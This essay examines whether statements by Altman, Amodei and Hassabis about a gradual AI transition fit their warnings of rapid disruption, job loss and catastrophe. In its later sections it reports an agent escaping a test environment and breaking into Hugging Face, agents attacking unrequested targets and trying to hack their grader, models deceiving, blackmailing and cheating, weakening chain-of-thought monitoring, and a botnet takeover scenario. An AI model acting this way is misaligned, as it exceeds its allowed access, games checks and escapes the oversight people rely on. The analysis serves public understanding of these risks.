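# Can AI leaders' claims of a gradual transition be squared with their warnings of rapid disruption?

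## What the claims are and who makes them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that living through the singularity, the period when machines surpass human intelligence and technology advances rapidly, would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He has continued to make both kinds of statement. In October 2026 he told Fortune magazine that his company's flagship model was not a threat to humanity's existence, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. On 30 November he posted on X that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control; NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) has the full text.

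Altman and at least two other leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, have publicly described a transition that people will adapt to step by step. They have also warned of AI that builds its own successors, heavy losses of office jobs, and catastrophe.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its dangers by 2016. He offers reassurance less about how the change will feel than about what people can do, arguing that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Yet in January 2026, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, had called the coming period a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

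Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). He has since stepped down as its chief executive, as Nolan (2026) reported on 5 August in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and is now the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His statements since August are therefore weaker evidence of what Google DeepMind will do than his earlier ones. In a WIRED interview, *Demis Hassabis on the future of work in the age of AI*, he guessed that the transition would be incremental rather than sudden. In a July 2026 essay, summarised in Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, he estimated that the impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times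 the speed.

### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the heads of top AI laboratories who had signed, and noted that Meta's leaders had not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at launch above 350. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, wrote "over 300" on the same day, which is consistent with Roose's figure if read as a minimum. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who shared a Turing Award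 with them for work on neural networks, had not.

Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told Roose that the text was only 22 words long so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign it. He thought a list of 30 proposed measures would dilute the message. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked for a specific measure, a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few were from the leading laboratories.

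The text's brevity attracted the laboratory heads, but it also limits what anyone can infer from their signatures. The sentence contains no probability of extinction, no date, no forecast of how fast AI will improve, and no call to stop or slow anything. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis endorsed a ranking of priorities, and a person can rank a danger very high while thinking it unlikely, as most people do with nuclear war in any given year.

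Hendrycks also described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such worries only in private. If he is right, at least some signatories were more worried before May 2023 than they said publicly. He organised the statement and had an interest in presenting it that way, but his account fits the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, where the organisation writes that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should make the extent of that concern common knowledge.

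### Four terms that the speakers use loosely

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house think tank, describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, a new technical paradigm, better coordination among many AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence without expecting AI to design its own successors.

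Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which could last months or decades. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers the bottlenecks that might prevent very rapid progress and concludes that none is decisive: software improvements may become harder to find, laboratories may have to retrain each new model from scratch, and the experiments that reveal better methods may need too much computing power. Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had already started. Under the definition above, that is true only if AI was then near human level, which he more or less claims in the same essay.

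Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. It is full when the process needs no human involvement, and leaving out the word "full" causes much confusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term RSI for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says that AI has not reached that point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the term in September for AI's growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. On 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, though they might be able to soon. His two remarks are consistent, even though the second sounds like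 a retreat, because in September he meant partial self-improvement and in November he meant the full kind.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory into ordinary use by firms and households, happens at its own pace. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve beyond their present level, since most of the economy has barely begun to use them. Slow diffusion can also delay the effects of new capabilities. Hassabis told WIRED that factories and robots would still have to obey physical laws after AGI arrived, so its full effect on the physical world might take another decade or more. He added that other people expected it sooner.

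### Five questions that a statement may answer

When a company head says that the transition will be gradual, or violent, the word "transition" can stand for at least five things.

Speed can mean how fast AI improves. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete on their own has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Doubling every four months multiplies the length by eight in a year, compared with a little over three at the earlier rate. Outsiders can measure this kind of speed, at least roughly, and two people who give different figures for the same months cannot both be right.

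Continuity, the absence of sudden jumps in a curve, is a separate matter. A capability that doubles every four months never jumps, but after three years it is 512 times what it was, so calling a curve smooth doesn't tell the listener how steep it is. Hassabis's interviewer raised an example of a sudden jump, the suggestion by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that whoever reaches AGI ten minutes before a rival may never be caught. One could reject that forecast and still expect the fastest technological change in history.

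Other claims concern how daily life feels, such as Altman's "impressive but manageable." People stop noticing a novelty once they are used to it, a tendency psychologists call habituation, so calm is poor evidence that little has changed. These claims also depend on whose life the speaker has in mind, since a year that feels uneventful to most people can be a disaster for those whose occupation disappears in it.

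The number of people who lose work is the most concrete of the five. It depends on what AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, and how many new jobs appear meanwhile. Altman predicts in his reassuring essay that whole classes of jobs will go away, and Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the main risks. Both men could be right about the technology and wrong about job losses, because employers may be slow to reorganise.

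The last kind of claim is about the likelihood of catastrophe, a probability that cannot be observed in any ordinary month. A tail risk is a very bad outcome that a speaker thinks is possible but less likely than not. Company heads tend to discuss the likelihood of catastrophe without giving a figure. Altman told Fortune that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. That puts his tolerance below 10% but leaves open what he thinks the odds are. The French report *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* says Hassabis has spoken of a "non-zero" probability of disaster, which could mean anything from one in a million to near certainty. Amodei objects to treating the odds as fixed, because he thinks they depend on how developers and governments act. Any estimate he gave would then have to be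 conditional, with one figure if the industry is careful and another if it races.

Two statements conflict only if they answer the same question about the same period and under the same conditions. Hassabis's descriptions "incremental" and "ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution" conflict less than they seem to. Historians often say the Industrial Revolution lasted about a century, so a change ten times as fast would take a decade, which is about the time he allowed for AGI to work its way through the physical world. This arithmetic is rough, and he may not have had it in mind.

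Two of Altman's statements do conflict, at least on paper. An opinion article, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, quotes him at a conference in 2015: "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He then added a remark about the great companies that would come in the meantime. His 2025 statement is also about what will probably happen, but it describes a manageable outcome. The 2015 line may have been a joke, as the article allows, or Altman may have changed his mind in the ten years between the two. Amodei has publicly changed his. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023 and that he now favoured it. A difference between statements made years apart is therefore weak evidence that someone holds contradictory views.

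### Two explanations

One possible explanation is that the leaders' claims are compatible. On this view, the leaders expect AI to improve quickly but smoothly, with most people adjusting as it does and many losing their jobs. They also see a tail risk of catastrophe that good decisions can reduce. Each public remark describes one part of this outlook, and the claims conflict only when a listener mistakes an answer to one question for an answer to another.

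The rival account is that AI leaders change their emphasis to suit the audience. In its usual form, selective emphasis, the speaker stresses different parts of what he believes to different audiences and says nothing false to any of them. Suspicion of this kind dates back to the extinction statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued that apocalyptic talk served Altman's marketing, and the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Other critics, Bove reported, thought that the talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation. When Anthropic floated a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI three years later, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at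 Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

These critics mostly treat the warning as the sales pitch. The reassurance is just as open to suspicion, since it suits customers, nervous employees and voters who might otherwise demand strict laws. Anyone who argues that leaders fit their message to their audience has to say in advance which audience should hear which message. Otherwise the explanation would fit any record.

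The two explanations can also both be true. A speaker can emphasise different things to different audiences without saying anything false only if the claims are compatible, so showing that they are compatible would not refute the charge that leaders tailor their message. Only a real contradiction, on one question and at about the same time, would refute the first explanation. The best evidence on the second is what one person says to different audiences within a few weeks, and especially what a company writes where misstatements carry legal penalties, as in the S-1, the registration document it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

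## The argument that the transition will feel gradual

Altman made the fullest case for a calm transition in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short, informal blog post. Readers have to put the steps of its argument in order themselves. He concludes that living through the singularity will probably feel manageable, and he bases this on four claims: people can adapt to almost anything, they soon stop marvelling at new technology, progress follows one smooth curve, and AI will make the world rich enough to try policies it could never try before.

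### How the argument works

Altman argues from history that people will adapt. They moved into new kinds of jobs after the Industrial Revolution, and he expects them to find "new things to do and new things to want" again. He imagines how modern work would strike someone who farmed to survive a thousand years ago, and suggests that this farmer would think many of our jobs were fake and that we were only playing games. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over machines, because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines.

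Altman moves freely between habituation, which is ceasing to notice a change, and adaptation, which is being able to cope with it. But someone can stop noticing a change that is slowly ruining them. In Altman's examples of habituation, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a novel, or are amazed that it can produce a small computer program and soon wonder when it will create a whole company. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects.

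The claim about the curve is the only mathematical one. Altman writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If some measure of AI capability, C, doubles every T years, then C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T). The ratio between the level s years from now and the level today is C(t + s) / C(t) = 2^(s/T), which does not depend on the date t. With a doubling every year, capability five years from now will always be 32 times the present level, and capability five years ago will always have been one thirty-second of it. Someone who has always lived on such a curve has therefore always seen a steep rise ahead and a nearly flat stretch behind. Altman asks readers to remember how a forecast of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like. The argument is that people managed the steep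 rise they faced in 2020, so they should manage the next one.

This inference has two weak points. The ratio stays the same at every date only while T stays fixed, and Altman himself raises the possibility that it won't. If AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or a month, he writes, the rate of progress will be "quite different"; taken literally, research would run 10 or 120 times as fast. On a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, the stretch ahead really is steeper than the stretch behind, and the years from 2020 to 2025 are a poor guide to it. The argument also assumes that people feel growth as a ratio. With a doubling every year, each year adds roughly as much as all the earlier years together, so if strain depends on the sheer amount of novelty that people have to absorb, the strain doubles every year as well. (Nor does smoothness fix how short the doubling time is.)

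Getting used to AI won't help people who lose their jobs to it, and Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will go. He answers that the world will get richer so quickly that it can "seriously entertain new policy ideas", though he doesn't name them. He expects a new social contract to arrive piecemeal, through changes that look large only after a few decades. Four months earlier, he was more guarded about what growth achieves on its own. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) quotes a February essay in which he wrote that health and prosperity tend to improve on average, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined". The essay also floated a "compute budget" for everyone, a share of the computing power that runs AI. By his own account, then, new wealth makes it possible to compensate those who lose out, but somebody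 still has to decide to do it.

### The upheaval in the same essay

Altman also predicts a good deal of upheaval in the same post. He describes three self-reinforcing processes. Researchers use today's AI to build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he adds that this differs from a system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. And once people have built the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", the robots might do the mining, refining, driving and factory work needed to make more. He thought that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

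Altman writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in "the most important ways", but are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time in "still-very-important-ways". These remarks are consistent because the first concerns private life and the second concerns the world's capacity to do things. He expects people will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Meanwhile, he expects intelligence and energy to become abundant and machines to go an unknown distance beyond human level, and says humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next. In his account, some people will choose to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces, though many will live much as they do now.

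Even in his most reassuring essay, Altman was more confident that the 2030s would be strange than that they would be familiar. He wrote that life "may" stay the same in some ways but is "likely" to change greatly in others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noticed the "may" too. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* he objected that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes, so the forecast amounts to little more than a prediction that people in the 2030s will be alive. The objection is fair, though Altman can reply that these things matter most, which is a reasonable value judgement. But his list of what will stay the same leaves out work, which fills most adults' days.

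Altman's reassurance also depends on conditions that he sets out late in the essay, after the forecast. People must first solve the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". They must then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Even so, he expects that "some things will go really wrong". He doesn't say how likely people are to meet these conditions, so it is unclear whether his claim that life will "probably" feel manageable assumes they will or already allows for the chance that they won't.

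### From a preference to a forecast

Two years earlier, Altman had advocated a gradual transition. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, he argued that it would be better than a sudden one because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He gave the same reason for releasing successively more powerful systems instead of holding them back until AGI was ready.

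In his 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", Sam Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that takeoff could then be slow or fast. He said many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was early AGI and a slow takeoff. Part of the reasoning concerned compute overhang, a stock of computing hardware that a new method could exploit all at once. If AGI arrives early, less hardware has accumulated, so a sudden leap is less likely. On this view, moving fast now could make the transition more gradual later. That conclusion was convenient for a company about to move fast, though that doesn't make it wrong.

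By January 2025 Altman had become more certain about reaching AGI. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it and was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence, TIME reported. In June, the title of his essay "The Gentle Singularity" answered the question he had left open in 2023, whether the transition would be slow or fast. He mentions that the insights behind the GPT-4 and o3 models were hard-won and would "take us very far", and he has the five years of experience since 2020, but neither is direct evidence about the speed of a later stage in which AI does much of the research.

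Readers at the time disagreed about what position Altman had taken. Fortune (2025) took the title of his June essay to mean that he expected a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff, while noting that some people on social media accused him of hype. Its reporter used "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. In that sense, Altman's remark that takeoff had started fits his description of larval self-improvement well, and doesn't depend on AI having reached human level. The following month, Altman said "No one knows what happens next" on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. He could believe this and still think a gentle outcome probable, but it is harder to square with his claim in the June essay that "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

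### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He called it the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch, and added that it would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI.

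According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also said that AI had been moving along an exponential curve and that nobody could point to one defining moment as the tipping point, which is the same smooth curve as in 2025. The exact wording deserves some caution because this is the newspaper's paraphrase, and the same article presents his tentative forecast about robots as a prediction that they will be commonplace by 2027. The article quotes his next remark directly. Altman said that this was one of "those decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another", as the time of OpenAI's founding had been.

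Altman describes a curve that can go one way or another, which is less comforting than one smooth curve. The two paths differ in who controls AI. He thinks the choice is between "AI authoritarianism", in which one company or one model becomes "the machine god", and liberty, in which the technology goes to everyone. So he can consistently hold that capability rises smoothly while the question of who controls it does not settle itself. But he no longer describes a transition that people merely get used to. In 2025 he wished for progress through superintelligence to be uneventful, but he later said that putting AI in everyone's hands "may be a little messy". He also said, four months before he publicly called for limits, that questions of safety and jobs remained unresolved but were not the central fight of the moment.

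Much of the argument that followed was about the word "singularity". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, in a loop too fast for people to follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later described the result as a point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that Altman now seems to use the term differently from the people who gave it that meaning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Altman's 2025 essay was self-contradictory and never defined the term. He is right about the missing definition, but "self-contradictory" is too strong, at least for the two passages on the 2030s. The two men are closer on gradualness than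 they sound. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Marcus doubting that there will be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. He does reject the idea that it is happening in this decade.

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Riemer and Peter apply Vinge's definition of the singularity to Altman's claim and find that today's systems fail both parts of it. A trained model's parameters are fixed, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. And "surpassing" human intelligence, they argue, assumes that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, when machines far exceed us at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. The point about fixed parameters is true of a single model, but it doesn't address Altman's claim of "larval" self-improvement, which is about people using one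 generation of AI to build the next. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code, though in loops that humans start. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise reported that humans still selected the research goals.

A more basic problem with counting the July remark as support for the 2025 forecast is that Altman's idea of the singularity includes the quiet early years, so it is bound to look gentle at first. For the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's telling, the singularity is an unmistakable break, after which progress becomes impossible to predict. For Altman, it begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, so every new capability can count as another sign of it. Altman hasn't said what he would accept as an unmanageable year, so the forecast can't yet be tested.

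The other two leaders describe the curve in similar terms. In May 2026 Hassabis said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity" and, as Shivam reports, described current progress in AI agents as a dress rehearsal. If these are the foothills, the steep part is still ahead, and present calm is a weaker guide than Altman takes it to be. Around then Hassabis also put the possible impact at 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*; his July figures, ten times the impact at ten times the speed, also multiply to 100. Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. In this coverage, neither man says that daily life will change slowly. Hassabis came closest when he told WIRED that his guess was an incremental transition, but he was talking about how fast the world can change and did not claim that people would get used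 to it.

### Being used to AI and ignoring it

Altman's argument depends most on people getting used to AI, and Mowshowitz disputes that they have. Altman writes that "most of us are pretty used to" digital intelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is clearly false if "us" means the people of the world or of the United States, and plausible but still wrong if it means Altman's readers. Even Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, admitted that he hadn't found the time to work out what o3-pro, then a new OpenAI model, could do for him.

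He argues that people are used to AI only in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses, take those for granted and don't notice how much more is available. He explains the calm of 2025 in the same way. There were fewer scams, deepfakes and leaps in productivity than the technology already allowed, mostly because people didn't know what was possible or hadn't got round to it. If he is right, the calm should fade as people use more of what AI can do, whereas Altman's view implies that it should grow with exposure.

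AI researchers have the most exposure to AI. In the two weeks around the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,100 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI in case it becomes necessary. This slightly supports Mowshowitz's view, but the evidence is weak because researchers also know more about the dangers than most people do, and they asked only for a contingency plan.

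Altman can reply that his conclusion is about how living through the transition will feel, and that someone who ignores a technology stays as calm as someone who masters it. Mowshowitz concedes that people get used to weird things "remarkably quickly". Someone who barely uses AI has little to adjust to today, and if her use grows a little each year, she adjusts a little each year. This is what Altman means when he writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit". His claim looks right about how most people feel in an ordinary year.

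The reply makes habituation useless for the rest of his argument. In 2023 Altman wanted a gradual transition because it would give people and institutions time to understand and respond. But people have to notice that something is happening before they retrain, move, vote or demand rules, and a public that has stopped paying attention will waste that time. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* suggested that gentleness might be the most dangerous aspect of this singularity, and this is one way it could be. Altman's own metaphor fits this concern. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In standard physics, a traveller who crosses the horizon of a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual at that moment.

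Mowshowitz argues that people can't adapt to every change. Some changes, like decapitation, kill them. Others deprive people of the resources they need or set them against a competitor too capable to compete with. He also rejects the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Earlier machines were tools, and the people they displaced went on to do other things that the machines couldn't do, but a superintelligence could do the new jobs too. In chess, he recalls, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone for a while, until the human stopped adding anything.

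On jobs, Altman answers that people care about people. Chess partly supports him, because spectators still want to watch humans play each other, and Mowshowitz allows an exception for things that count only if a human does them. So they disagree about how much paid work falls under that exception, and neither offers an estimate. On changes that kill people, Altman offers only the condition that people solve alignment first. Mowshowitz objects that "solve the alignment problem" names the difficulty without indicating how to overcome it or how hard that might be. He has the stronger argument here, because people's ability to get used to change is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. The forecast of a manageable transition therefore applies only to futures without one.

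James Pethokoukis, an economic commentator who is enthusiastic about technological progress, was more interested in why Altman was making the argument than in whether it worked. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* he called the essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative" to Amodei's recent warnings about jobs and to Pew Research Center polling in which 17% of Americans took a positive view of AI, against 56% of experts. He thought Altman was making radical change easier to accept by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental. This plausibly explains the essay's title and tone. It explains the contents less well, because Altman would hardly have said that whole classes of jobs are going away if he had meant only to soothe readers. A motive to persuade also isn't evidence that the claim is false.

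Pethokoukis was sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have historically taken a long time to raise productivity as they move from the laboratory to the market. When he wrote in June 2025, he could see no sign of a short timeline in broad economic data, business adoption rates or financial markets. This is a stronger reason to expect calm than habituation, because people would face less change each year and wouldn't have to stop minding it. But Altman can't simply use this argument, because he tells people who lose their jobs that the world will be getting richer "so quickly", which requires AI to spread through the economy fast. If it spreads slowly, jobs will be lost more slowly, but the wealth meant to compensate for those losses will also arrive more slowly.

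## The same leaders' warnings of rapid and dangerous change

Altman's forecast of a manageable transition covers only futures without a catastrophe. Amodei has written at more length about the other futures than Altman or Hassabis has, and his warnings start from a definition. He first gave it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how much good AI could do, and Amodei repeated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* fifteen months later. What he calls "powerful AI", or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would have these properties:

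- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, through text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so better than the most capable people.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and works through them alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
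- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design robots for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may hold them back.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specialising.

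The number and speed of AI copies matter as much as their intelligence. A million copies that each think ten times as fast as a person do as much thinking in an hour as ten million equally able people. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and that the reader must advise a major government on what to do. He supposes that the geniuses can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, the low end of his own range.

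The adviser has five worries. The country might be hostile, which Amodei calls autonomy risk. Terrorists might hire its people, or a dictator or a rogue company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment by being so good at everything. The large amount of new technology might also destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee.

The definition alone does not imply any of this. Amodei based his hopes on the same "country of geniuses", and in September 2026 he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A reader who thinks AI that capable is decades away should discount his hopes for medicine as well as his warnings.

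The picture also describes only one moment. In *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one objection is that the geniuses would "very obviously" keep improving AI and go into full recursive self-improvement. One reply is that AIs robustly smarter than people would see that building something much smarter still would endanger them, and would hold off until they had solved the alignment problem for their own purposes. Even if the reply is right, it offers people little comfort, because on the same view these AIs would rush past humanity in every strategic ability that didn't carry that danger.

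### A smooth curve that speeds up

Amodei expects this soon because of scaling laws, the observation that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. Public opinion swings every few months between thinking that AI has hit a wall and expecting a breakthrough to change everything, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in capability throughout. If the increase continues, which he says isn't certain, he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

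He adds that this probably understates the pace. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which helps the company build the next generation sooner. He thought that one generation might be building the next autonomously in as little as one to two years, between early 2027 and early 2028.

Progress can follow a smooth curve and still be a runaway process, as a toy model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that developers need six months to build the next model, and that each new model helps them build its successor in 80% of the time the last one took. The first six intervals are then about 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1, 2.5 and 2 months. If the first interval is g and each interval is r times the one before, n models take g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months, which never exceeds g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. Here that limit is 30 months, so an unlimited series of models could fit into that time even if each improved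 on its predecessor by only an ordinary amount.

No real industry could do that, because experiments need computing time that better software can shorten only so far, so r would rise back towards 1. People who dismiss the feedback loop and people who fear it mostly disagree about how soon r would rise, and whether AI would already be far beyond human level by then.

Amodei's confidence is hard to pin down. He writes that nothing in the January essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood", but a little later he gives powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. In October 2024 he had said it could be as little as one to two years away, and in June 2026 he again wrote of a year or two. His earliest possible date has moved later as time has passed, which is a reason to lean towards the later end of his range, though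 it doesn't mean a prediction has failed.

### From faster research to lost control

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that unchecked AI self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The argument in his essays and OpenAI's recent statements is roughly as follows.

AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so new models arrive closer together. Careful testing doesn't speed up as much, because people have to design the tests and think about the results. In the toy model, if testing takes two months, developers finish the sixth model before they have finished testing the fifth. They can either wait and risk falling behind competitors, or test less. Amodei thinks commercial incentives push companies towards testing less.

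More testing might not be enough. Models behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous trait can arise in training and fail to appear in any test. Developers also monitor models while they work, but this is getting harder. They can now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that reading it may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today.

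If AI builds its successor with no human involvement, a flaw in one generation can shape the next before anyone notices. Anthropic writes that full self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that it "might" increase the risk of humans losing control.

The argument still needs a reason why a model would do harm. Amodei says that models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating that their developers didn't intend, and that training is closer to growing something than to building it. He therefore rejects the view that AI can't turn dangerous unprompted because developers train it to follow instructions. He also disagrees with those who say that training on many different goals will inevitably teach AI to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. He thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof.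 Models are psychologically messy, he says, with many humanlike motives picked up from human writing, and they don't pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency.

His own position is in between. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. He doesn't need to predict which of these will happen to argue that one of them might. This argument is harder to refute than the claim that power-seeking is inevitable because it claims less, but for the same reason it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

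Mowshowitz thinks Amodei was unfair to people who are more worried than Amodei is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he summarized Amodei's essay as warning that AI might kill everyone, then warning readers not to take that too seriously, speak too plainly about it or ask for anything too costly. He also called some of Amodei's descriptions of the pessimists straw men. Mowshowitz has a point about the tone, since Amodei calls some of the worried "quasi-religious". But Amodei's middle position doesn't depend on the pessimists being foolish, and he treats misalignment as a real danger even though he rejects their main argument.

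### How Amodei's warnings hardened in 2026

In January, Amodei thought the most constructive course was to press for limited rules while people learned whether stronger ones were necessary. By June he wanted binding rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, he wrote, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses.

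His main new evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software weaknesses had, he said, disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious autonomy risks perhaps not long after. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse), and that governments be able to block a model that fails, much as regulators ground unsafe aircraft. He added that the most powerful systems might, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

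In his September essay, Amodei gave two more reasons for alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was doing more to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He described a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

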